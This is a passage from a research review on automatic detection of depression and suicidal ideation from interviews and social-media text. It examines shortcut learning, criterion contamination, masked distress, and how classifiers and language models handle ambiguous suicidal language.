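Transcription errors are another possible explanation. ANDROIDS has no transcripts, and E-DAIC's transcripts leave out the interviewer, so Watawana and colleagues treated all audio outside the participant's turns as the interviewer's and transcribed it automatically. The resulting interviewer text for E-DAIC includes "Thanks for watching!", which Ellie probably didn't say. If the software turns pauses or background noise into words, the interviewer's text may contain information about how the participant spoke or where the recording took place. Watawana and colleagues acknowledge that transcription errors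 could affect the comparison.

Classifiers can clearly use interviewers' lines as a shortcut, but the size of the effect depends on the corpus and the model. On DAIC-WOZ, the effect may disappear when different interviews are used for testing.

### When the same conversation supplies the score

The label in DAIC-WOZ comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in separately, but in some studies it comes from the same conversation that the model reads. A clinician asks about each symptom and scores the answers, and the researchers then test whether a model can predict the score from the transcript. This is an example of criterion contamination, where a predictor agrees too well with the score it should predict because both come from the same information.

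Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, call such tests "Mirror" evaluations. To measure the inflation, they gave 110 people at a university two interviews in succession. The first, a life-history interview, resembled a first appointment with a therapist and covered work, relationships, health and coping. The second, a diagnostic interview, had ten yes-or-no questions about depression in the past two weeks. Each yes added one point to a diagnostic score. Participants had also filled in the PHQ-9.

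The researchers then asked three language models to judge from each transcript whether the person had each of the ten symptoms. For the comparison with the PHQ-9, they also gave the models that questionnaire's items. These are the results for GPT-4 Turbo:

| Measure | Diagnostic interview | Life-history interview |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correlation with diagnostic score | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| F1 for individual symptoms | 0.94 | 0.52 |
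| Average error in number of symptoms | 0.32 | 1.23 |
| Correlation with PHQ-9 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Rank correlation with PHQ-9 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The diagnostic interview gave far better predictions of its own score, but this advantage largely disappeared when the target was the PHQ-9. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to a few extreme scores, still favoured the diagnostic interview by 0.06 to 0.11 for all three models. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in each correlation. With about 110 people, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.67.

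Li and colleagues describe the Mirror result as a test of reliability. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, such as whether two people scoring the same interview get the same total. Validity is whether that total reflects depression. When the transcript contains "Have you had trouble sleeping almost every night?" followed by "yes", the model only has to record the answer. It acts as a second scorer, and a correlation of 0.90 shows that it does this well. If the participant misunderstood the question or concealed a symptom, the interviewer and the model would make the same mistake and still agree.

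The other correlations support this interpretation. The diagnostic score correlated with the PHQ-9 at 0.58. If the model's prediction were just a slightly inaccurate copy of that score, it should correlate with the PHQ-9 at about 0.90 × 0.58, or 0.52, and the actual correlation was 0.53. The same calculation for the life-history interview gives 0.57 × 0.58, or 0.33, well below the actual 0.55. The life histories therefore seem to contain information about people's PHQ-9 scores that the diagnostic score missed, although giving the models the PHQ-9 items may account for some of the difference.

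The life-history result is less impressive for individual symptoms. Participants had an average of 1.83 of the ten symptoms, so answering "no" for every symptom would have been right about 82% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo was right 79% of the time. Its precision was 0.37 and its recall 0.40, which would normally give an F1 of 0.38, so Li and colleagues must have averaged the reported 0.52 differently.

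Many false positives came from distress that had passed. The prompt restricted the models to the past two weeks, but they sometimes counted remarks about getting better or about a family history of mental illness. The life-history interview also included questions about two symptoms, sleep and appetite. Removing either symptom from the scores barely changed the correlation, so they don't explain the result.

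Most participants were students with few symptoms, so the correlations could differ in a clinic. The models, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 70B, are several generations old. Newer ones might do better with life histories, but they would not make the Mirror test more informative about validity, because the answers and the score would still come from the same interview.

This complicates Fisher and colleagues' finding that classifiers were most accurate on structured clinical interviews. Where the interview was also used to make the diagnosis, some of that accuracy may arise because the classifier and the diagnosis were based on the same answers.

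### Auditing the benchmark

Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, examined how far researchers can trust scores on these corpora. One danger is that parts of the same person's interview end up in both the training and test data, which lets a model recognise the person instead of the depression. They cite a review of 66 studies in which at least six made this mistake and another sixteen gave too little detail to tell.

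To rule it out, they trained on 274 of the E-DAIC participants, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each participant. They compared a classifier trained on the participants' words, a probability from GPT-OSS 120B after processing the whole dialogue, and a model combining the two.

| Input | Macro-F1 | AUC | Depressed participants found | Others correctly cleared |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
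| Participants' words | 0.621 | 0.647 | 43 of 86 | 141 of 189 |
| GPT-OSS probability | 0.686 | 0.825 | 58 of 86 | 138 of 189 |
| Both | 0.723 | 0.768 | 54 of 86 | 155 of 189 |

The combined model's macro-F1 of 0.723 is the highest that Ishikawa and Duke know of under this procedure, but the model missed 37% of the depressed participants. GPT-OSS alone ranked people better than the combined model did, even though it had no training on E-DAIC labels.

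The audit also tested whether the official E-DAIC test set of 56 people can show which method is best. Ishikawa and Duke compared 96 combinations of inputs and learning methods. The combination that did best in cross-validation on the other 219 people came 20th on the official test, and the one that did best on the official test had come 41st in cross-validation. When they resampled the test participants 4,000 times, the official test's winner came first in only 32% of the samples. Each participant is 1.8% of the test set, so a lead of a few points may depend on two or three people. The comparison between Ellie's lines and the participants' has the same problem, since it used only 35 people.

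High scores did not transfer to other corpora either. A Chinese text classifier had an F1 of about 0.95 on interviews from its original corpus but a macro-F1 of 0.265 on MODMA, another Chinese corpus. Its AUC on MODMA was 0.672, so it still ranked people better than chance, but its cutoff for labeling someone depressed no longer worked.

In the last experiment, the most relevant to surface cues, a language model rated short stretches of each participant's speech for how much they concerned depression. Ishikawa and Duke gave their classifiers symptom-dense and symptom-light stretches from the same people. The text classifier's estimated probability of depression was 0.422 higher on the symptom-dense stretches, while the audio classifier's hardly changed (−0.004).

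A higher score is appropriate when a depressed person describes their symptoms, but that can't explain the whole increase. Only 31% of the participants were depressed, so even if all their scores had jumped from 0 to 1, the overall average would have risen by only 0.31. The other participants' scores must also have risen, by at least 0.16 on average. Some of them may have described real but milder symptoms. Others may have talked about past problems or ones they didn't have, and the experiment can't separate these cases.

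The audio detectors in the DepFlow study were barely better than guessing, and a classifier that has learned very little will give similar scores to different stretches of speech. The flat audio score therefore doesn't show that audio models detect something deeper.

### Should a classifier use the questions?

Clinicians also pay attention to the interviewer's questions. A psychiatrist who read "How long ago were you diagnosed?" in a transcript would reasonably infer that the patient had a diagnosis. Follow-up questions also reflect the judgement of an interviewer who heard the patient's answers. Ishikawa and Duke similarly argue that symptom-dense text is "not necessarily invalid" as evidence, because talk of mood, sleep and suicide is clinically meaningful.

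If the questions are useful for this reason, a model should be able to use them without training on a dataset's labels. Lin tested this in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* by giving 11 language models without such training only Ellie's half of the DAIC-WOZ interviews. The median AUC was 0.59, slightly better than chance, compared with 0.75 when the models read the participant's speech or the whole dialogue. Ellie's questions therefore seem to carry some clinical information, but much less than the participants' answers. Models trained only on the interviewer's lines probably score high because they learn which lines of this script go with which label.

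Lin's models were fairly small, with at most 21 billion parameters, and gave their ratings without writing out any reasoning. A stronger model might infer more from the questions. But Longformer's drop to 0.53 on the DAIC-WOZ test interviews also suggests that the questions carry little sound clinical evidence, since such evidence should still help with new participants who answer the same interviewer.

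Even accurate inferences from the questions may be of little use. If a doctor asks several follow-ups because she suspects depression, a classifier that relies on them only repeats her suspicion. It could also miss depression or detect it wrongly in a clinic where the doctor asks everyone the same questions or has too little time to ask any.

Some researchers now leave the interviewer out. *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026) warns that the prompts allow shortcut learning, and *SIGMA* (2026) describes a system that removes the interviewer's turns from both the text and the audio. This prevents a model from using the questions directly, but it also makes some answers ambiguous. Without the question, a model can't tell whether a participant's "no" is a reply to "do you have disturbing thoughts" or to "do you still go to therapy now". Some of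 the shortcut also remains, because only people who were asked a follow-up question will have answered it. For example, "about ten years old" still suggests that Ellie had asked about a diagnosis.

Ellie's follow-ups are least helpful for detecting depression that nobody has noticed. A depressed woman who has never seen a doctor about it can truthfully say she has no diagnosis, and Ellie will move on as she would with someone who is well. If the woman also says she has been sleeping fine and feeling good, neither Ellie's questions nor the woman's answers will show that she is depressed.

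## Masked distress: when the text sounds fine

Depressed people often tell others that they are fine. This is popularly called "smiling depression" or "high-functioning depression", but neither is a DSM-5 diagnosis. Someone who hides their symptoms may still meet the criteria for a major depressive episode, because DSM-5 requires significant distress or impairment, not both. They may also have persistent depressive disorder, which *Understanding High-Functioning Depression in Adults* describes as a depressed mood lasting two years or more with at least two other symptoms. Others have too few symptoms for either diagnosis. "Masked distress" therefore means hiding distress, playing it down or surrounding it with reassurance, whatever the person's diagnosis.

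*High-functioning depression* describes people who keep performing well at work or as carers and call themselves "just tired". Clinicians may then blame overwork or perfectionism. *#MyDepressionLooksLike*, a study of posts under that hashtag, found 236 tweets about hiding depression. One person smiled to avoid being asked what was wrong, and another didn't want to seem vulnerable. These people were willing to discuss depression on Twitter, so their tweets can't be used to estimate how common concealment is. In *On being and having*, an interview study of people with bipolar disorder, one participant hid their depressive phases so well that their mother didn't believe the diagnosis.

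Stigma affects some groups more than others. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) reviews earlier findings that men are less likely than women to seek help, and less likely to be diagnosed when they have the same symptoms. Veterans report fewer symptoms than civilians despite more exposure to trauma. Some mothers hide their distress because they fear being judged, while fathers may say they are failing to cope rather than that they feel sad.

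The effect on a classifier depends on what still reaches the page. These invented examples show three possibilities:

| What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|
| Describes distress without emotion words | "The dishes have been in the sink since Sunday. I've let my sister's calls go to voicemail all week." |
| Mentions symptoms but adds reassurance | "I'm awake at four most mornings and food tastes of nothing, but I'm managing. Work's fine." |
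| Gives no sign of distress | "Lovely weekend at the lake with the kids. Back to work tomorrow!" |

A classifier has to infer a feeling from behaviour to recognise the distress in the message about dishes. The message about waking at four includes two symptoms, so the difficulty is deciding how much the reassurance should count against them. The message about the lake contains no symptoms and no behaviour that suggests distress.

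### Working out an unnamed feeling

People often write about depression without naming it. *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (2025) reports that 27% of the tweets labelled as depressed in one dataset contained no word such as "depressed" or "depression". Some of those tweets presumably used other emotion words, such as "hopeless", so the share that described distress only through events or behaviour is probably smaller.

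In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues tested whether language models could infer an emotion when its name was hidden. They collected about 33,700 Reddit posts containing phrases such as "I feel anxious", blanked out the emotion word and asked 14 models to supply it. The dataset, EXPRESS, covers 251 emotions. GPT-4o, the most capable general-purpose model they tested, chose the writer's exact word 31% of the time, or 36% when the prompt included four similar posts with their answers.

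An exact match is a strict standard, since "furious" and "enraged" would count as different answers. Shu and colleagues therefore also converted each word into ten yes-or-no features, covering eight basic emotions and positive and negative sentiment. GPT-4o matched all ten features 39% of the time, or 44% when given similar examples.

Even these figures understate the model's performance. Three emotion experts read 213 posts in which GPT-4o's word and the writer's had different features, without knowing whose word was whose. By majority vote, they preferred the model's word in 97 posts, preferred the writer's in 89, and thought both fitted in 5. They reached no majority in the other 22. The experts often disagreed with each other (kappa 0.21), which suggests that many of the posts had more than one reasonable answer.

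In other ways, the test was too easy. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained to fill gaps in text, matched GPT-4o given no examples, at 32%, so some of the score may come from knowing which words people usually write in such sentences. The posts also kept other emotion words. In one published example, a writer who has just been given a film role says they are "scared", so a model only has to supply a synonym to find the hidden word, "afraid".

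When the models were wrong, they often chose a milder word than the writer's, such as "angry" for "furious" or "afraid" for "terrified". A screening classifier with the same tendency might detect distress but underestimate its severity.

Even if every emotion word were removed, a model wouldn't have to work out the feeling from the situation. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this with word vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers based on the words it usually appears near. The researchers identified the emotion in a comment from the average of its word vectors, which discards word order. After they removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym, the AUC was 0.78 to 0.81, about one point lower than before. The remaining vocabulary was enough to identify the emotion, just as the remaining vocabulary was enough when researchers deleted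 depression keywords.

Newer benchmarks restrict the clues further or use a different task. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026) bans about 70 words and phrases from its texts, including expressions and postures such as "smiles" and "slumped shoulders". An acceptable text shows that a student is nervous by describing her refreshing a web page every few seconds while her exam result loads. *CAREBench* (2026) has a model imagine that it wrote a story and rate how positive or negative the events made the writer feel. Both tasks are closer to interpreting the message about the dishes than guessing a missing word is, but they concern everyday emotions, not depression. Models have also improved since GPT-4o, so its EXPRESS score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

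Some evidence suggests that models also struggle with indirect distress in conversation. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), models' responses improved matters in 68% of simulated depression scenarios but only 35% of psychosis scenarios. The researchers suggest that people in the depression scenarios named their symptoms, while those in the psychosis scenarios mostly described what they did. But psychosis and depression differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of wording.

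### 555 interviews that didn't ask about symptoms

Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, tested language models on interviews with 555 people who were not asked directly about psychiatric symptoms and could easily leave them out. Participants talked about stressful experiences, their emotional responses, how they coped and who supported them. In one version, the interviewer asked them to describe the previous day, a very positive event, a very negative event, a time they felt accepted and a time they felt rejected.

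Clinicians separately interviewed the same people with the SCID and diagnosed major depression in 81 of them (14.6%). The diagnosis came from a different conversation, so the study avoids the criterion contamination of the "Mirror" evaluations.

The researchers gave each transcript to five language models without any labelled examples. For each condition, they prompted the models to give a short explanation followed by "Yes" or "No". The last row of the table is for a program that always answers "No", which is right for the 474 people without depression.

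| Model | Accuracy for depression |
|---|---:|
| LLaMA 3 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.85 |
| Always "No" | 0.85 |

GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy of 0.86 means it made between one and six more correct decisions than the program that always answers "No". Three of the models did worse than that program. For anxiety, the best model's accuracy was 0.72, below the 0.73 that always answering "No" would get.

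The study's averages imply that GPT-4.1 Mini identified 23 of the 81 depressed participants and missed 58, a recall of 28%. The researchers counted certain words in the model's explanations and reported the averages to two decimal places, separately for the depressed participants it identified and those it missed. Only one split of the 81 fits all those averages. Given its accuracy, the model must also have wrongly flagged between 17 and 22 of the other 474 people. A little over half of its positive answers were therefore correct, so a positive answer was informative even though the model missed most of the depressed participants.

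All five models were also more accurate for men than for women. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, scored 0.91 for men and 0.82 for women. If depression was less common among the men, a model that mostly outputs "No" would be more accurate for them even if it detected depression no better in men than in women.

### Did reassurance outweigh the symptoms?

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models often detected symptoms but gave them less weight when a person also seemed to be coping. To investigate, they searched GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations for three groups of keywords: symptoms, impaired functioning (such as being unable to work), and "protective context", which covered coping, social support and preserved functioning. The table gives the average number of matches per explanation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between people the model identified and people it missed.

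| Keywords | Depression, found | Depression, missed | Anxiety, found | Anxiety, missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Symptoms | 3.35 | 3.69 | 3.52 | 4.20* |
| Impaired functioning | 0.57 | 0.16* | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Protective context | 0.78 | 1.33 | 0.74 | 1.28* |

For depression, the only significant difference was that explanations for missed cases mentioned impaired functioning less often. They also mentioned protective context more often, by about the same amount as for anxiety, but this difference was significant only for anxiety (p = 0.25 for depression). The estimate for depression was less certain because there were fewer depressed participants. The results therefore suggest that talk of coping could contribute to missed depression, but they don't establish it.

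The symptom counts are harder to trust because the keyword search seems to have ignored negation. Zhu and colleagues print one explanation that notes an absence of "persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness" and ends in "No". All three symptoms are on the keyword list, and the researchers describe no step for excluding denied symptoms. Under the published rules, this explanation would score three points for symptoms the model had ruled out.

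For depression, anxiety and PTSD, explanations with more symptom words were more likely to end in "No". This may be because a model that answers "No" lists the symptoms it didn't detect. Many symptom words in the explanation of a missed case therefore don't show that the model detected those symptoms and still answered "No".

The protective category includes "therapy" and "therapist", although people in therapy may be more likely to be depressed, and it includes "family" even when the family is the source of the distress. Zhu and colleagues also caution that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. For example, a model could cite coping to explain a "No" even if coping played no part in that answer.

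Giving some weight to coping is reasonable. Holding the other counts constant, an increase of one standard deviation in protective words multiplied the odds of a "Yes" for depression by 0.46 and the odds of a SCID diagnosis by 0.62. For words about impairment, the corresponding factors were 2.0 and 1.4. Both counts were related to diagnosis in the expected direction, but they were more strongly related to the model's answers. The model may have given these cues too much weight, as a classifier can do with negative tone. However, the words came from the model's own explanations, which would probably match its answers more closely than the diagnoses regardless.

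Asking about symptoms directly seems to help. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* (2025) used a language model to rate 24 symptoms from interviews with people at risk of schizophrenia. In open-ended interviews, the model rated depression, anxiety and guilt too low. For symptoms that patients report themselves, its predictions were more accurate when based on structured interviews about symptoms, although it still underestimated depression and anxiety.

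### Reassurance that insiders don't believe

People from a writer's own community may recognise distress that outsiders miss. Aquilina and colleagues collected 1,198 posts from Reddit forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. At least four people from the relevant group and four outsiders rated the distress in each post as none, mild, or moderate or worse. Only the insiders knew which forum a post came from. Nobody assessed the writers clinically, so the ratings show how readers interpreted the posts, not whether the writers were depressed.

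In one post, a veteran insisted he wasn't in a crisis and asked readers not to feel sorry for him. He also described going to sleep with clenched hands, unsure whether he was having a heart attack or a "PTSD spiral". Other veterans rated his distress as moderate or worse, while outsiders rated it as mild. One veteran explained that "we have a habit of hiding our true feelings/emotions". In another post, a pregnant woman joked that her baby would burst out of her as in the film *Alien*. Mothers rated her distress as at least moderate, while outsiders saw none.

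Insiders didn't always rate distress higher than outsiders did, though. When a veteran wrote about struggling with fireworks, other veterans called his distress mild, while outsiders rated it higher. Overall, both groups saw at least some distress in 77% of posts.

The researchers then gave language models the same rating instructions and compared their ratings with the insiders':

| Rater | Rated too high | Rated too low |
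|---|---:|---:|
| Olmo-3-7B | 42.5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 23.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.6% | 33.7% |
| Human outsiders | 18% | 19% |

The open-weight models, Olmo and Qwen, mostly overestimated distress, while Claude Opus 4 mostly underestimated it. Most of the posts were chosen because their language suggested distress or a need for support, which could encourage high ratings. In a random sample from the same forums, Claude Opus 4 still rated 30% of posts too low and 6% too high. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may err differently, but the results show that models don't all share a bias towards accepting people's claims that they are fine.

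More reasoning did not make GPT-5 better at recognising serious distress. Of the posts that insiders had rated moderate or worse, it underestimated 39% with minimal reasoning effort and 47% with high reasoning effort.

The closest examples of masked distress are the 231 posts that outsiders rated as less serious than insiders did. The language models rated these posts too low 13% to 41% of the time. They often avoided the outsiders' mistake, but not necessarily by detecting hidden distress, since a model that overrates distress in all posts would also rate these posts higher.

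### Feelings that are over, or never named

To understand the errors, Aquilina and colleagues read two open-weight models' reasoning for 37 posts. They chose the posts to represent different kinds of errors and successes, so this part of the study can't show how common each pattern is.

The models sometimes discounted distress that had passed. A non-binary person described worrying for weeks about coming out to their parents, then said it had gone well. Insiders rated the distress as mild, but Qwen3 rated it as none because the problem was resolved. The models also sometimes accepted only named feelings, such as anxiety or sadness, as evidence. For example, Olmo discounted a veteran's "Ugh" about a missed phone call partly because it didn't name a feeling.

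The instructions encouraged both habits by reserving "mild" for negative feelings the writer explicitly mentioned and telling raters to ignore fleeting distress. The human raters had the same instructions but seem to have applied them less literally. A classifier's failure to recognise unnamed feelings may therefore come partly from its prompt.

Discounting past distress is sometimes correct. Veterans rated one post about a past suicide attempt as showing no distress because the writer had recovered and returned to work, while outsiders rated the distress as moderate or worse. Models can also make the opposite mistake. GPT-4 Turbo counted past distress in the life-history interviews. A recovered person is hard to tell from someone who says "that's all behind me now" to end the conversation.

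Aquilina and colleagues also found that the models relied on dramatic phrases. In a short post to other men, one writer said he had "lost all hope", and both models rated his distress as moderate or worse largely because of those words. A model that gives such phrases heavy weight but otherwise detects distress only when the writer names a feeling will overestimate distress in people who exaggerate and underestimate it in people who don't complain.

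### When there is nothing to detect

If people with and without depression are equally likely to write a message, no text classifier can use it to tell them apart. By Bayes' rule, the message leaves the probability of depression unchanged. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people are depressed, and 30% of each group write only cheerful messages like the one about the lake. Those messages come from 30 depressed people and 270 others, and nothing in the text distinguishes the two groups. Flagging all 300 would raise 270 false alarms, and flagging none would miss 30 cases, however capable the classifier is.

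However, text that seems cheerful to a reader may still contain some statistical evidence of depression. For *DepressLLM* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 3,699 people in South Korea described a happy memory and a painful one. The table shows the AUC of two methods for predicting a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, tested on people whose memories had not been used for training.

| Method | Happy memories | Painful memories |
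|---|---:|---:|
| Prompted GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.662 |
| Classifier trained on numerical representations of the text | 0.742 | 0.726 |

GPT-4o could infer little from the happy memories, but the trained classifier did about as well with them as with the painful ones. It's unclear what the classifier had learned. The psychiatric patients and healthy controls in the study may have differed in age or circumstances as well as mood, and people of different ages tell different stories. Participants were also told to talk about something happy, which isn't the same as hiding depression.

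Researchers rarely have data from people known to be concealing their depression. They use substitutes, such as withholding Reddit users' posts in depression forums or pairing depressed voices with cheerful sentences, but neither shows what people write when they don't want anyone to know they are depressed.

### When the questionnaire sounds fine too

Someone who tells friends that everything is fine may say the same on a questionnaire. *High-functioning depression* warns that the PHQ-9 may fail to capture symptoms in people who minimise their distress. If researchers use it as the reference standard, they will wrongly label some of these people as healthy.

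When labels come from the PHQ-9, people who hide their depression on it are labelled healthy, which makes a classifier look better than it is. Suppose 100 people in a study are depressed, but 30 of them hide it both in their writing and on the PHQ-9. The classifier finds 60 of the 70 who answer openly and none of the others. Its reported recall is 60 out of 70, or 86%, but its true recall is 60%. If an improved version recognised one of the 30, the researchers would record a false alarm. Training on these labels also trains the model to treat reassuring texts by depressed people as signs of good health.

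Moon and colleagues looked for errors of this kind in their own labels. They selected 16 people for whom their model, DepressLLM, was highly confident but disagreed with the PHQ-9 at a cutoff of 5. Two psychiatrists reviewed the texts, and both agreed with the model in 12 cases. In 10 of these, the person had scored below 5 but both psychiatrists thought the text suggested depression. They proposed that some participants had little awareness of their own mood or experienced distress as physical symptoms. One participant seemed resigned to feeling bad, asking "Isn't everyone like this?", and may have under-reported it as a result. People can therefore give misleadingly low scores without meaning to hide anything.

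The review shows only that the questionnaire could be wrong. The psychiatrists judged the same texts as the model, without interviewing the participants for the review. They also commented on the model's explanations, which may have influenced their judgements. In several cases, they noted that the person's current mood was unclear or that the model had given too much weight to past events. A sad life story can mislead psychiatrists as well as classifiers, especially when they cannot ask how the person has felt in the past two weeks.

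A SCID interview reduces this problem because the clinician can follow up on vague answers. This may be one reason the PHQ-9 missed more than half of the SCID-diagnosed patients in the South African study, although it's unclear from that study whether patients scored low because they concealed symptoms on the questionnaire or for other reasons. But a SCID interviewer still depends mostly on what people are willing to say, so someone who also hides their symptoms from the clinician will be labeled healthy, and a classifier that labels them the same way will be scored as correct.

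## Ambiguous suicidal language: false alarms and misses

Recurrent thoughts of death or suicide are one of the nine DSM-5 symptoms of depression. People who have these thoughts often leave them unsaid or only hint at them, while other people use suicidal language to complain about homework. A classifier that relies on such language can therefore flag people who are only complaining and miss people who are having suicidal thoughts.

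### Seven kinds of ambiguity

Imagine a simple keyword reader that flags any text containing "suicide", "suicidal", "dead" or "die". These invented examples show the error it usually makes with each kind of ambiguity:

| Kind | Example | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Idiom or exaggeration | "One more spreadsheet and I'll die." | False alarm |
| Irony | "Rain again. Suicidal with joy." | False alarm |
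| Quotation or lyrics | "The play ends on 'I wish I were dead.' Great cast!" | False alarm |
| Concern for someone else | "My brother says he's suicidal. How do I help?" | False alarm |
| Past thoughts | "I was suicidal at nineteen. So glad I stayed." | False alarm |
| Passive ideation | "I wouldn't mind not waking up tomorrow." | Miss |
| Euphemism | "I'll be leaving soon, and not for another town." | Miss |

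Passive suicidal ideation is a wish to be dead or not to wake up, without a stated intention to act. The message about the brother is a false alarm only if the task is to assess the writer, since the brother may well need help. Some people also joke about suicidal thoughts they really have, so flagging an ironic message may or may not be a false alarm.

A longer list of phrases reduces misses but adds false alarms. *Lexicography Saves Lives (LSL)*, by Schoene, Ortega and colleagues (2024), reprints a list of 50 English words and phrases that O'Dea and colleagues proposed in 2015 and others have reused. The list includes "never wake up" and "better off without me", so it would catch some passive ideation. But it also includes "last day" and "time to go", which would flag someone writing about leaving a job.

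No list can include every euphemism, especially across languages. Schoene and colleagues point out that the English "kick the bucket" has a Danish counterpart about putting down one's wooden clogs and a Turkish one about horseshoes, and none of the three contains a word for death. Translating an English list doesn't solve this, because a literal translation may not match what people write. "My suicide letter" can be translated literally into grammatical German, but German speakers would normally write "Abschiedsbrief", a farewell letter.

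### Where human readers disagree

In *Detecting Potentially Harmful and Protective Suicide-related Content on Twitter* (2021), Metzler, Baginski and colleagues labelled 3,202 English tweets that contained terms such as "suicide" or "kill himself", after excluding common misleading phrases, including "suicide squad" and "political suicide". In a random sample of about 1,000 of the remaining tweets, 34% were still off-topic, and only 6% were personal accounts of suicidal thoughts or attempts without any sign of coping. A program that flagged every tweet in the sample as such an account would have been right 6% of the time.

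The off-topic category covered suicide bombings, euthanasia, metaphors and jokes. It also included exaggerations when annotators couldn't tell whether the writer was serious. This rule makes labelling consistent but doesn't establish what writers meant, so an ambiguous exaggeration by someone who was suicidal would count as off-topic. The rule made sense for Metzler and colleagues, who wanted to measure how much of each kind of content people see and considered a wrongly included tweet worse than a missed one, but a screening programme might prefer the opposite rule.

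Two people independently labelled 750 further tweets. Their agreement was good for the six main content categories (kappa 0.70), but only moderate for whether a tweet was about actual suicide or off-topic (0.44). The reported precision and recall imply that they agreed on about 94% of the tweets on the second question, because nearly all of them were clearly about suicide. But they agreed on only about a third of the tweets that at least one of them considered off-topic.

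Metzler and colleagues also trained classifiers on their labels. The table shows how well two of them identified the 57 personal accounts of suicidal thoughts or attempts in the test set:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weighted word counts | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.45 |

BERT raised far fewer false alarms but missed just as many of the accounts. It still labelled as suicidal 32% of the tweets that were not serious or not clearly serious. These 13 tweets included four exaggerations, two sarcastic remarks, two mentions of song lyrics or band names, and two statements that the writer was not suicidal.

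Tweets about past suicidal thoughts caused a different kind of disagreement. BERT labelled 13 tweets as stories of coping that one annotator had labelled as suicidal. The other annotator gave four of them the same label as BERT, and the researchers considered only two to be clear errors. Many of the ambiguous tweets described past suicidal thoughts and only implied that the danger was over.

Researchers often deal with such disagreements by removing the texts that cause them. For *SuiChat-CN* (2026), Wang, Yu and colleagues had 17 language models label 11,189 conversations from Chinese group chats, then excluded the 36% on which the models did not reach a two-thirds consensus. They also discarded conversations on which their human annotators could not agree. For *Beyond the Flag* (2026), Krishnan, Ahn and Kim used 450 sentences written by a clinician, who deliberately made 45 of them impossible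 to classify on their own. The researchers left those 45 out of the test. Removing these texts makes the remaining labels more reliable, but the resulting scores are weak evidence of how a classifier handles real ambiguity.

### Texts written to hide the intent

To test whether models recognise indirect wording, researchers need texts by people who are known to be suicidal but don't say so. These are hard to obtain, so Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, had a language model write substitutes. Each prompt combined elements such as a difficult situation (for example, unemployment or bereavement) and a habit of thought (such as treating one failure as total failure). The texts had to hint at a wish to disappear or die without mentioning death. The researchers kept a text only if two annotators both recognised suicidal ideation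 in it. The dataset, DeepSuiMind, has 1,308 texts in this version.

Li and colleagues then collected replies to these texts from eight chatbots and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply was suitable for a suicidal person. The share of suitable replies ranged from 36% for Llama-3-70B to 86% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Li and colleagues conclude that most models have difficulty detecting implicit suicidal ideation, but the test doesn't measure detection directly. A reply had to encourage the person to seek support, among other requirements, so a model could detect the danger, reply kindly and still fail.

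A second experiment also suggests that the models had problems beyond detecting distress. The researchers told the models that the person had been expressing concerns about purpose and belonging, and instructed them to respond carefully. Harmful replies became less common for seven of the eight models, but suitable replies also became less common for six. If the models had failed mainly because they didn't notice the person's distress, this hint should have made suitable replies more common. But the hint didn't mention suicide, so the experiment doesn't rule out missed suicidal ideation as a cause.

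The more serious objection is that no suicidal person wrote these texts. Each is labeled suicidal because a language model was prompted to write it that way and two readers agreed that the hidden meaning was visible. Real hints may be more ordinary, or make sense only to a friend. The dataset also has no texts by people who are tired, grieving or unemployed but not suicidal, so a program that flagged every text would have perfect recall and precision.

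### Passive ideation and the level of danger

For *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan and colleagues instead collected 516 real posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. A psychiatrist assigned each post to one of four levels based on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale. "Indicator" covered posts that mentioned suicide without any clear sign that the writer was at risk. "Ideation" covered passive thoughts of death, hopelessness and significant distress. "Behaviour" covered active thoughts with signs such as considering a method, and "attempt" covered past or imminent attempts and acute crises.

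The researchers compared OpenAI's moderation service, which platforms use to flag harmful content, with language models whose prompt defined the four levels. "High-risk F1" in the table counts the two upper levels as positive and the two lower ones as negative. The last row shows results for a program that labels every post as an attempt.

| Method | Macro-F1, four levels | High-risk F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
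| OpenAI moderation, best version | 0.395 | 0.860 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.505 | 0.789 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.773 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.562 | 0.836 |
| Always "attempt" | 0.15 | 0.79 |

The moderation service's high-risk F1 was 0.860, only modestly above the 0.79 that flagging every post would have scored, because 65% of the posts were high-risk. The service often overestimated the danger, placing 21 of the 54 ideation posts and 69 of the 123 behaviour posts at the attempt level. On 405 of the clinician's single sentences, of which only a third were high-risk, its high-risk F1 fell to between 0.40 and 0.43, below the 0.50 that flagging every sentence would have scored.

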